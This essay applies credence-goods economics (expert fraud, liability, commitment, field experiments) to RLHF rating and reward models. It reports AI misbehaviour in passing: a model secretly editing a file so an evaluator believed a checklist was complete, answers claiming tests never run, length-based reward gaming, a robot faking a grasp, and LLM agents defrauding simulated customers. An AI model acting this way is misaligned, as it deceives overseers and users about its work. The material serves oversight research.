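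A liability rule would outlaw the cheap tariff, and total surplus would fall back to 105.5. Dulleck and colleagues use this point to challenge the usual view that liability cures credence-goods problems. The point applies when customers differ in v, but when they differed in h, liability did better than any menu of tariffs. Discrimination by value isn't always profitable, and when it is, it can also lower total surplus.

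Customers who differ in both respects may face all three kinds of tariff at once. In one example with four types of customer, Dulleck and colleagues find that the expert earns most if she offers one type a partly honest tariff. Under this tariff, she gives the right treatment 35 percent of the time and otherwise sells the minor treatment, whatever the customer needs.

All these results assume that the expert posts the price of the major treatment in advance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer contrast them with a 1999 model by Hugh Richardson, in which customers also differ in v but every customer treated gets the major treatment. His expert commits herself only to the price of a basic repair. After the diagnosis, she can say that the basic repair won't be enough and name a price for the upgrade. A customer who learns nothing from her recommendation will pay up to hv extra, so the expert recommends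 the upgrade to everyone if hv exceeds C − c. With v = 150, she does this when h is above 53 percent.

The evidence for discrimination through advice comes mainly from the computer industry. Dulleck and colleagues describe how IBM in the 1980s sold its full range through trained staff who advised buyers on the capacity they needed, while computer warehouses sold low-powered machines without advice. Dell later offered similar advice to large clients, but business customers who bought from its website usually got more capacity than they needed. In the model, this change would follow if buyers at first differed mainly in how much they gained from a computer and later mainly in how much capacity they needed. But nobody measured either difference, and falling hardware prices could also have caused the change by making spare capacity cheap. Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubted that any industry discriminates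 exactly as Lemma 5 describes.

Competition removes both distortions. When treatments are visible, rival experts charge every type of customer the cost of treatment, 20 or 100. An expert can sell bad advice only by making it cheaper than good advice, and she cannot go below these prices without making a loss. But having several experts in town may not be enough. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list full order books, loyal customers, travel and search costs, and collusion as other sources of market power.

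### How commitment and homogeneity depend on each other

Under the honest tariffs for customers with different risks, a major treatment costs 160 or 180, which is more than the 150 a cure is worth. A customer who could leave after the diagnosis would refuse the treatment, so Lemmas 4 and 5 still rely on commitment even though they drop the homogeneity assumption.

Dulleck and colleagues assume that a visit costs every customer at least (1 − h)(C − c), rather than imposing commitment outright. This keeps the honest price of the major treatment from exceeding v. For a customer with h near zero, the minimum is about 80, but a visit in the example costs 10. They say that cheaper visits would complicate the analysis without changing the results, but they compare honest service only with overtreatment, and in the example undertreatment changes the outcome.

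If customers are free to refuse, an honest expert again can't charge a markup above 50. With one tariff, she charges 70 and 150, and seven customers in eight come. The right to refuse acts as a price cap and raises total surplus from 67.5 to 74.4. With two tariffs, honest advice no longer pays. She does best to sell the minor treatment for 100 to the customers with the lowest risks and the major one for 140 to everybody else. (As before, this assumes that an expert who earns the same either way is honest.)

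| | Who gets what | Expert's profit | Customers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Committed, one tariff** | 75% honest treatment, 25% none | 45 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| **Committed, two tariffs** | 50% honest treatment, 50% always major | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Free to refuse, one tariff** | 87.5% honest treatment, 12.5% none | 43.8 | 30.6 | 74.4 |
| **Free to refuse, two tariffs** | 27% always minor, 73% always major | 50.7 | 5.3 | 56 |

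Price discrimination therefore raises total surplus by 2.5 when customers are committed and lowers it by about 18 when they aren't. As with identical customers, an advance fee would solve the problem. The expert could attach a fee of 30 to the honest tariff and then charge 70 or 150, for the same totals of 100 and 180 that committed customers pay.

Whether a uniform price survives without commitment also depends on whether customers are alike. The earlier condition, that d exceeds (1 − h)(C − c), assumes that everyone has the same h. Consider competing experts who are liable and whose treatments are hidden, and let h again vary evenly from 0 to 1. The uniform price is 60. If every customer had an h of 1/2, the threshold would be 40, so a diagnosis cost of 50 would be high enough to protect that price.

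But a customer who knows that his h is 1/10 has little reason to fear a second diagnosis. A rival who specializes in minor treatments could charge him up to 54 for a job that costs her 20. If she posted 50, she would attract everyone with an h below 1/6. For any diagnosis cost at which a visit is still worthwhile, some customers have a low enough risk to switch to such a rival. A high diagnosis cost can therefore substitute for commitment when customers are identical, but not when some are nearly certain that their problem is minor.

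### When the expert can see the difference

Doctors and mechanics often have some idea of what a customer can pay, even if they post one price list for everyone. Fong argues that cheating can then take the place of price discrimination. In his model, the expert is liable for fixing the problem, but customers cannot see which treatment they receive. If all customers are alike, their occasional refusals of treatment keep the expert honest. The following example, with free diagnosis, shows how that changes when customers differ.

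Curing a minor problem is worth 60 to every customer. Curing a major one is worth 180 to half of the customers and 140 to the other half, and the expert can tell the two groups apart. One problem in four is major, and the treatments cost 20 and 100 as usual. The expert posts prices of 60 for the minor treatment and 140 for the major one.

- **Low-value customers** gain nothing from a major treatment at 140, so a single lie in a hundred would make them refuse it every time. She is honest with them. They accept one major recommendation in three, just seldom enough that lying wouldn't pay.
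- **High-value customers** gain 40 from a major treatment they need and lose 80 on a false one. If she were always honest, they would always accept, and she would then lie about every minor problem. In equilibrium she lies about one minor problem in six. Two in three of the major recommendations they hear are then true, so their expected gain from accepting is zero, and they also accept one in three.

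The expert cheats high-value customers because the price is low relative to what treatment is worth to them. If she could post two price lists, she would charge them 180 for a major treatment and tell them the truth. With a single list, charging 180 would lose her the low-value customers with major problems, who would go untreated. That price is therefore more profitable only if more than two thirds of customers are high-value. At that price, she would be honest with everyone.

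Fong also predicts that experts target customers who are expensive to treat. Selective cheating can make the service worse too, because customers may withhold useful information for fear of being targeted. A driver who needs his car for work tomorrow might not tell the mechanic, although knowing this would help her decide which repair to do first.

Customers who distrust a recommendation can also wait. Fong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment Delay in Credence Goods Markets*, study a market in which delay makes treatment less effective but lets the customer learn how serious his problem is and whether the expert was honest. If waiting does little harm, experts cheat and customers delay even when all customers are identical. When the expert can see which customers value treatment highly, she is more likely to defraud them, and they are more likely to delay. When she can't, low-value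 customers are more likely to wait, and they bear the losses from minor problems left untreated. This is plausible, because an expert who can't tell customers apart has to treat them alike, and those who value a cure least have the least to lose by waiting. This reversal in who delays doesn't by itself mean that low-value customers are lied to more often.

### What customers know

Consumer guides often advise people to read up on their problem before they see an expert, or at least to sound as if they had. In *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services*, Hyndman and Ozerturk (2008) test this advice in a model close to Fong's. The expert can see how much each customer would value a cure for a major problem, but the customer may not know this himself.

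With the numbers above, if no customer knows whether a major treatment is worth 140 or 180 to him, they all value it at 160, so the expert charges 160 and is honest with everyone. If half of the customers learn their true value and the expert can see which ones have, she does best to lower the price to 140. She then lies to informed high-value customers about one in six minor problems and to uninformed customers about one in twelve, but never lies to informed low-value customers. If only a third of customers were informed, she would keep the price at 160 and lie only to informed high-value customers, about one in fifteen minor problems.

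Hyndman and Ozerturk prove that no equilibrium exists in which the expert cheats only uninformed customers. More information also makes the market less efficient. In the example with half of the customers informed, the loss from untreated problems rises from 10.7 to 11.7 per customer. Customers gain nothing in either case, so the expert bears the added loss.

Consumer guides, however, tell drivers to find out what is wrong with the car, not what a new transmission would be worth to them. Hyndman and Ozerturk also consider customers who get a rough indication of whether their problem is serious. The expert is then honest with everyone, whether or not they have this indication and whatever it suggests. She charges the full value of a major treatment, so a customer gains nothing even from a true recommendation, and he would refuse if there were any chance of a lie.

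Customers benefit from knowing their own risk in the setting of Lemmas 4 and 5. If they all knew only that the average h was 1/2, the expert would charge 100 and 180, serve everyone honestly and keep the whole surplus of 80. Once each customer knows his own h, customers keep 22.5 of a total surplus of 67.5 under one tariff, or 10 of 70 under two. The total surplus falls because the expert tries to limit the customers' share. Jost, Reik and Ressi (2019) point out in *Information in a Monopolist's Credence Good Market* that earlier work on monopoly had concentrated on verifiability and liability, and they study information instead.

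### Patients, passengers and drivers

Some evidence suggests that knowledge protects customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may hesitate to propose a doubtful operation to a colleague. But doctors and their families may also be healthier or more aware of the risks of surgery, and either would lead to fewer operations even if every surgeon were honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention, as a casual observation, a newspaper report that mechanics defraud women more often than men.

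Field experiments avoid the problem of differing health by sending out customers whose needs the researchers know. In the Swiss dental experiment described earlier, Gottschalk and colleagues also varied how well off their patient appeared. When he gave no sign of having sought other advice, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment significantly less often if he appeared well off.

That is the opposite of what Fong's model predicts if a prosperous patient is one who values treatment more. Dentists may instead have taken his appearance as a sign that he was educated, would ask questions or knew how to complain. The experiment can't separate these interpretations. Using a single patient kept the teeth constant, but the result therefore rests on how dentists reacted to one man presented in two ways.

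A taxi experiment in Athens separated the effects of knowledge and income more cleanly. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, had assistants take 348 rides posing as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners, with either high or low apparent income. Passengers who seemed not to know the city got significantly longer detours. Those who seemed not to know the local fare rules were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. Apparent income had no detectable effect.

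Drivers thus matched the fraud to what the passenger didn't know. They could take a detour (overtreatment) with anyone who didn't know the route, but a false surcharge (overcharging) worked only on someone who couldn't check the bill. A Greek from another city could be taken on a detour, but he knew enough about fares to spot a false surcharge.

The result also fits the distinction between free and committed customers. In Fong's model, the expert is honest with low-value customers because they would refuse a doubtful recommendation. A passenger in a moving taxi has already accepted the ride, and the fare rules are the same for rich and poor. The driver still has reason to consider how well the passenger knows the route, but no longer how much he would have been willing to pay. Dental patients can leave, so how much they value treatment could matter more, but the Swiss experiment recorded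 only what dentists recommended to one patient, so it doesn't show which patients would have refused.

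## AI evaluators who must choose among the outputs they are shown

Many people who rate AI models' answers can't reject all of them, just as a taxi passenger can't turn down a ride halfway through. These raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and must choose the better one. Developers then use many such choices to shape what the model writes.

Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual form:

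1. Developers take a language model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. They have this model write pairs of answers to many prompts, and raters pick the better answer in each pair. The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers in line with the raters' choices.
3. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

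Learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons is still the standard approach, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026).

### The parts of the analogy

| In the market | In preference training |
|---|---|
| **Expert** | the language model |
| **Customer** | the rater |
| **Customer's problem** | what the prompt calls for |
| **Diagnosis** | the model's reading of the prompt |
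| **Treatment** | the model's answer |
| **Price** | the reward |
| **Cost of treatment** | the penalty for departing from earlier behavior |

Suppose a user asks why a report on his company's database takes ten minutes to load. The cause may be a missing index, which takes one line to add, or a bad design that requires rebuilding the database. A rater who isn't a database engineer can't tell which, even after reading two confident answers.

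All three kinds of fraud have counterparts here. An answer undertreats if it adds an index when the database design is at fault, and it overtreats if it rebuilds the database when an index would do. It overcharges if it reports tests that the model never ran. Raters' habits can favor such answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists higher scores for longer answers among the known faults of reward models, which in effect rewards overtreatment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close to overcharging, in which a language model changed a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge and the evaluator then believed that the model had completed a checklist.

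The analogy applies only where the model has information that the rater lacks. For many prompts the rater has better information, as when he sees that a birthday poem has the wrong name in it.

### Where the analogy fails

Experts in the standard model post their own prices, and Lemma 1 depends on this. A language model doesn't set its own rewards; its developer determines them by hiring raters and fitting a reward model to their choices. The fixed-price markets of Liu and Moriya, or of Mimra and colleagues' laboratory experiment, are therefore a closer match than markets where experts post their own prices. A developer could imitate equal markups, for example by subtracting a penalty for length until long and short answers earn the same reward, but this would only remove a reason to give the wrong answer, without adding a reason to give the right one.

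Raters also don't pay for the answers they are shown. A customer who expects fraud can refuse to buy, but a rater works for the developer and has no say in whether training goes ahead. He loses nothing when he rewards a bad answer, which harms later users instead. Those users can switch to another product, but this affects the model only if the developer notices and retrains it.

In the usual procedure, both answers in a pair come from the same model rather than from rival experts, so they can easily share a mistake. Reading a second answer therefore protects a rater less than seeing a second doctor protects a patient.

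The expert in the theory also plans, working out what customers will believe and accept and then choosing the most profitable advice. Training does not require this planning. If raters prefer padded answers, padding becomes more common because training raises the probability of whatever scored well. Results about which behavior is rewarded can therefore carry over from markets to training, but results that depend on what the parties expect of each other, such as customers' inferences from posted markups, need a separate argument.

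### Earlier uses of the idea

Andreas Stuhlmüller compared payment with reward signals in a talk published by his research organization, Ought (2019). He imagines someone asking experts, human or machine, whether to have laser eye surgery. The experts care only about the score the questioner gives them. The questioner can't check their conclusions, and he can't fully check their reasoning because they know far more than he does. Ought recreated this gap in knowledge with human participants, some of whom read an article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. Ought told one of these "experts" to be accurate and another to trick the judge. The judge, who hadn't read the article, had to pick between their answers after breaking the question into smaller ones he could check.

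Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, compare RLHF to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons. In that market, buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones, or lemons, so they will pay only an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. An RLHF rater can read an answer before he scores it, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that he can still reward a misleading answer over a better one. Suppose he thinks an event has a 10 percent chance. A persuasive claim would raise his estimate to 40 percent, while the same claim with its proper context would raise it only to 20 percent. If he rewards answers by how much they seem to have taught him, he will reward the claim more without the context. He is then worse off than if he had heard nothing, because when the true chance is 20 percent, an estimate of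 40 percent scores worse on average than one of 10 percent under the logarithmic scoring rule in their example.

Other authors apply the idea to people who use finished AI products. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 1,263 participants made estimates with the help of an algorithm whose quality they couldn't judge. An explanation of how it worked helped them notice its bias but made their decisions worse. Showing them the correct answer after every round improved their decisions. The blog post *Machine learning models and the market for lemons* (2023) describes a vendor that advertised the "most accurate" health predictions to hospitals that couldn't test the claim. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) presents a theoretical model of two competing AI providers. A provider with a better system can pay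 for certification, but only some users understand the certificate. For some parameters, both providers therefore sell the worse system, although welfare would be higher if one sold the better system.

These three works are mostly about "credence goods" in the second sense, which covers organic food. A hospital knows that it wants accurate predictions, whatever its patients need. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) is closer to the standard model because it deals with false billing. AI companies often charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider reports four, the user sees the same word but pays double. The paper proposes charging by the character, which users can count for themselves. In credence-goods terms, this makes the treatment verifiable.

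### Language models as expert sellers

Erlei put language models into the standard single-round market that Erlei and Meub later used for GPT-5.1. A customer who stays out of this market receives 1.6. The AI expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In 40 simulated markets for each set of conditions, AI customers always approached an AI expert when experts were liable and never otherwise. Human customers were more trusting, but without liability or verifiability, only 44 to 50 percent of them approached an AI expert, compared with 66 percent for a human expert. The next table shows the share of possible gains achieved in markets with human customers. The AI experts in it were instructed to maximize their own payoff.

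| Experts | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| **AI with instructions only** | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| **AI with data from human markets** | 38% | 43% | 83% |

Under verifiability, the AI expert with human data charged 4 and 8 for treatments that cost 2 and 6, so both markups were 2. Customers reacted as Lemma 1 predicts, and 67 percent approached the AI expert, about the same share as approached human experts. The model then gave every customer the minor treatment, though treating them honestly would have earned it just as much. Lemma 1 assumes that sellers act honestly when their profit is the same either way. Most human sellers did, but nothing in the model's instructions required it to.

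In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective. With neither rule in force, markets achieved 74 percent of the possible gains if customers could see the chosen objective and about 52 percent if they couldn't, so disclosure partly substituted for a liability rule. Disclosure cut the share of customers who went to a self-interested model from 53 to 11 percent and raised the share who went to a model instructed to maximize the total payoff from 20 to 58 percent.

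Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 agents trade for 16 rounds. Falling prices drew most AI customers into the market, but the AI experts kept cheating unless instructed to care about others. Being able to recognize an expert from earlier rounds had no consistent effect on welfare.

All these experiments impose commitment instead of testing it. They don't test training either. The models acted on instructions about money, so their fraud doesn't show which answers would have become more common if the models had been trained on raters' choices.

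### How a comparison resembles commitment

Unlike a committed customer, a rater cannot opt out by staying home before the diagnosis, but he sees two treatments and can choose between them. He is like the customer in Hu and Lei's main model, who can choose any treatment on the menu, except that the rater cannot decline them all.

A rater who must choose between two bad answers is like the committed customer who is billed 200 for a cure worth 150. The better answer gets a favorable label even though the rater would rather have neither. The mathematics of reward models shows that the label doesn't record this preference for neither.

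Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))].

Developers look for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely. But the right-hand side contains only the difference between the two rewards. If both rise by a constant k, every term on the left is multiplied by exp(k), which cancels. The predicted choices therefore stay the same, even if k differs from one prompt to the next.

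For example, let zero stand for an answer that is just good enough to use.

| | Reward of the better answer | Reward of the worse answer | Raters who prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two good answers** | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| **Two bad answers** | −5 | −6 | 73% |

The expected vote among a hundred raters is 73 to 27 on each prompt. More raters would measure the gap of 1 more precisely, but no number of them would reveal that the second pair lies 8 points below the first.

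*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the training loss shows whether one answer should score above another, but not whether either is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that a single score isn't a probability that an answer is correct. A developer who wants to use scores to block unsafe answers, or to pass hard questions to another model, also needs to calibrate them against real outcomes.

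The overall level of a reward model's scores for a given prompt depends on how the network happens to generalize, and the comparisons it is trained on can't correct that level. The scores may still look absolute, because every answer gets a definite number. Some developers remove the level on purpose. Rafailov and colleagues mention the practice of shifting rewards so that they average zero for every prompt, which makes training less noisy. Afterward, a prompt with only bad answers has the same average as one with only good answers.

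### Why the constant doesn't matter for ranking

The missing constant would be a serious flaw if training depended on it. In theory, it doesn't. The third phase of RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model. The number β sets how heavy this penalty is. The best possible model then gives answer y to prompt x with probability

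π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the earlier model's probability and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding k to every reward for the prompt multiplies the numerator by exp(k/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

Suppose the earlier model gave the two answers in each pair equally often and β is 1. The trained model then gives the better answer 73 percent of the time on both prompts. With a lighter penalty of β = ½, that share rises to 88 percent, again on both. The constant is the same whichever answer the model gives, so it can't favor one over another.

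Lemma 1 has the same structure. An expert's choice of treatment depends on the difference between her markups, so adding 50 to both prices wouldn't change her choice. In the market, the level of prices matters because customers consider it when deciding whether to visit an expert, a decision nobody makes in training.

The penalty acts like a cost of treatment. With rewards of 3 and 2 and β = 1, the trained model's penalty is 0.38 on the better answer, which it now gives more often than before, and −0.62 on the worse one. The markup, reward minus penalty, is therefore 2.62 for both. With the two bad answers, the common markup is −5.38, and the model still answers. The equal markups are unrelated to honesty, because the formula produces them for any rewards, including those from raters whom the answers misled.

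The formula also shows why indifference isn't enough. If a right and a wrong answer earn the same reward, their relative frequency doesn't change, so a model that gave the wrong answer nine times as often as the right one will continue to do so.

Rafailov and colleagues made practical use of the missing constant. Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it adds the same amount to all rewards for a prompt, so it drops out of the comparison formula. Their method, direct preference optimization, can therefore train a language model on raters' choices without fitting a separate reward model. It learns from the same reward differences as RLHF, so it gets no more information about the level of the rewards.

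Forced choice therefore does no harm when the aim is to rank answers, or when one of the two answers is sure to be good, as in Ought's experiment, where one expert was trying to be accurate. In an ordinary training pair, both answers may be bad. On the prompt with two bad answers, training works as intended and produces a model that usually gives the less bad one. An admission such as "I don't know" would be a third answer with its own reward, but the data can rank it above the other two only if raters can compare it with them.

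### What rating forms let raters express

Early work let raters decline to choose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's judgments of pairs of short video clips. A rater could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or mark them as incomparable. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data.

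Neither of these extra options lets the evaluator reject both clips. The evaluator may well rate two useless clips as equally good, which shows only that their rewards are close. A pair that the researchers discard adds nothing to the model's training, whether the clips were excellent or awful.

When Anthropic collected preferences for its early Claude models, raters talked with the model and had to choose between two possible replies. They could also add notes or rate the whole conversation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the screen they used. The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not allow ties, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this forced strict preference among the formula's limitations. It also notes that an answer gets the same reward whatever alternatives the rater saw beside it.

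On some newer forms, raters first score each answer separately on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then choose among seven degrees of preference. A preference such as "much better" shows only how large the gap between the answers is, but the separate scores show how good each one is, provided that the developer keeps them. If the developer records only which answer scored higher, a pair with scores of 5 and 4 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 2 and 1.

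Comparisons remain popular partly because separate scores have a drawback. According to the *Conclusion* of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, ratings on a scale contain more information than an order but are hard to calibrate. One rater's 3 may be another's 4, even when both agree on which of two answers is better.

### Raters who can't tell when to reject

Forced choice prevents raters from rejecting outputs, but it doesn't affect how well they could judge which ones to reject. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers specialists who can't solve a problem that spans several fields but can tell that a particular option is wrong. A chemist, for example, might see that two proposed drugs would both break down in the body. If she has to prefer one, her label won't record this, the most useful thing she knows, but a form that let her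 reject both would.

A reject button wouldn't help a rater who mistakes a bad answer for a good one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* cites the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but only moved in front of it. The human evaluator approved because it looked like a grasp, and so would have had no reason to press the button. The forum post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues more generally that distinguishing experts from charlatans takes some expertise.

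The standard model separates the two problems in the same way. Lifting commitment lets customers leave, but they still don't know whether they should.

Someone using a finished AI model can ignore any answer they dislike, and usually has only one to judge. In the setting researchers call consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and a less informed judge questions it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate, and when the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

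Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, measured how well people use the option not to delegate to an AI system. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgment or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15 percent of the time. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people would be right about 55 percent of the time on their own.

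With three lemons among the ten systems, a blind pick would be right 67.5 percent of the time, so most participants should have delegated. With nine lemons, it would be right only 22.5 percent of the time, so they should have refused. Participants who saw no information about the systems responded too weakly to the number of lemons, delegating too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. They also learned little from the feedback after each decision.

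An accuracy label helped, although a third of the lemons also had a high one. Participants mostly avoided systems with low labels, and their results improved clearly when three or six of the ten systems were lemons. The benefit was smaller with nine lemons, as it should have been, because only one of the four systems with a high label was good. Even a participant who delegated only to systems with high labels would have been right 34 percent of the time.

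A last group faced nine lemons and could see which system was good. They avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to the good system, fewer than they should have, and lost around 20 percent of what they could have earned.

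## Letting evaluators reject an output or ask another model

A rater who must choose between two bad answers can't report that both are bad. Developers can add an outside option, meaning a choice other than the answers shown. This helps only if they record and use that choice, and some of the best-known rating systems collect rejections but learn little from them.

### Votes for "both are bad"

On the public website Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. About 17 percent of the votes rejected both answers. A ranking of models can only count such a vote as a tie or leave it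 out, but it is the only one of the four that gives information about how good the answers are, rather than only how they compare.

When the models in a pair didn't change, the share of rejections still rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. However, the ranking held steady, and the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024.

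Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below his threshold. As better models appear, either the threshold rises or voters look harder for flaws. In the standard credence-goods model, a customer facing a single expert has one alternative, going untreated, whose value is fixed at zero. An Arena voter's position is closer to that of a customer with many experts in town, because his alternative improves when the competition does. The average model of August 2024 had an expected score of about 78 percent against the average model of May 2023, yet voters rejected about a fifth of all pairs in both months.

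A developer who pools rejections from 2023 and 2024 therefore mixes two standards. The drift is common to most models, so the developer can correct for it. Estimating each month's harshness from other models' pairs and subtracting it reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Forms for collecting training data use the option more sparingly. The instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human preferences, reserve the label "Neither response is valid" for egregious cases in which both answers score 1 or 2 for overall helpfulness. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) reports that pairs with this label in an earlier set from the same series, HelpSteer2-Preference, were dropped before training, so the reward model was not trained on raters' rejections of both answers.

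### Labels for single answers

Another approach has evaluators judge one answer at a time. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model on answers marked desirable or undesirable. Training makes desirable answers more likely, and undesirable ones less likely, than they were under the earlier model. They reported that KTO matched or outperformed training on pairs of answers for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

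Under this method, evaluators can mark two answers to the same prompt as bad, and training then makes both less likely, whereas a comparison would have favored one of them. But lowering the probability of bad answers raises the probability of others, and the marks don't show which of those are good. The marks may also not come from judging each answer on its own. Rho and Lee note that researchers often treat the winner of a comparison as desirable, although it was only judged better than the loser.

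### A reward model with a zero

Rho and Lee instead add the outside option to the comparison formula. The rater can choose A, B or neither, and neither has a reward of exactly zero. The chance that he chooses A is

exp(R(A)) / [1 + exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))],

where the 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting both. Adding a constant to both rewards now changes the predictions, so the level no longer cancels. The two pairs that looked identical under forced choice come apart:

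| | Raters who choose the better answer | Raters who choose the worse answer | Raters who reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two good answers (3 and 2)** | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| **Two bad answers (−5 and −6)** | 0.7% | 0.2% | 99.1% |

An answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often raters choose it to how often they reject everything. A positive reward means the answer is good enough for that prompt. The standard may differ between prompts, since a rater can accept a small error in a poem but not in a dosage.

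Developers can easily shift the reward's zero point by discarding rejections. If a developer thinks there are too many and discards half, every reward rises by log 2, or 0.69, and an answer that should score −0.5 looks acceptable. Discarding all of them, as with HelpSteer2-Preference, brings back the old formula.

The formula also assumes that raters choose between any two options in the same proportions regardless of what else is on the list. Suppose half of all raters would accept a certain answer, so its reward is zero, and the form shows it beside a near copy. The raters who disliked the first will dislike the copy too, so half still reject both and the rest split evenly. The formula then gives each answer a reward of log(25/50) = −0.69, and two adequate answers count as unacceptable. Pairs sampled from one model are often near copies. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a reward model picked the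 preferred answer about 70 percent of the time with two answers per prompt, but did worse than random guessing with four.

### Picking the best of several samples

Knowing the level of the reward matters when a system can withhold an answer, though it doesn't change ordinary training, where a constant added to every reward for a prompt still drops out. A common way to improve answers is to sample N and show the user the one with the highest reward. If all N are bad, the user still gets the least bad one.

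Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model meant to continue movie reviews positively. A sentiment classifier with added random noise replaced human raters. As N rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of bad answers the reward model accepted rose from 104 to 210. On a hard prompt, each extra sample is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad answer.

Their remedy is to raise the bar as the number of samples grows. They collect scores on hard prompts and find the share F(0) that falls below zero. The threshold τ for N samples then solves

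F(τ)^N = F(0).

If 90 percent of single answers to hard prompts score below zero, the threshold for 16 samples is the 99.3rd percentile of those scores, and the threshold for 32 is the 99.7th. The system draws 16 samples, stops if the best one passes the first threshold, and otherwise draws 16 more. If none of the 32 passes the second threshold, the system can decline to answer or pass the query to a person.

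| | Good answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Bad answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best of 32, bar at zero** | 1,539 | 74 | 210 | 177 |
| **Two batches of 16, rising bar** | 1,053 | 548 | 63 | 336 |

The rising bar stops 147 more bad answers, but also 474 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more than about three times as much harm as a good one does good, or if whoever takes over the rejected queries handles them well. Keeping the bar at zero and stopping early cuts the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but it gives no protection against bad answers, and 225 are accepted. The raters were simulated, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would reject the answers they should.

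### Letting the model decline

The model can also have an outside option. If it can reply "I don't know," it is like an expert who may turn a customer away, and whether it declines depends on the reward for doing so.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, and an admission of ignorance scores zero, so guessing is always better. Developers choose models and training methods by such scores. Of the ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

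They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the answer is right with probability q, the expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The table applies the rule to an answer with a 60 or 80 percent chance of being right. Its last two columns apply the same penalties to the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, as reported by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

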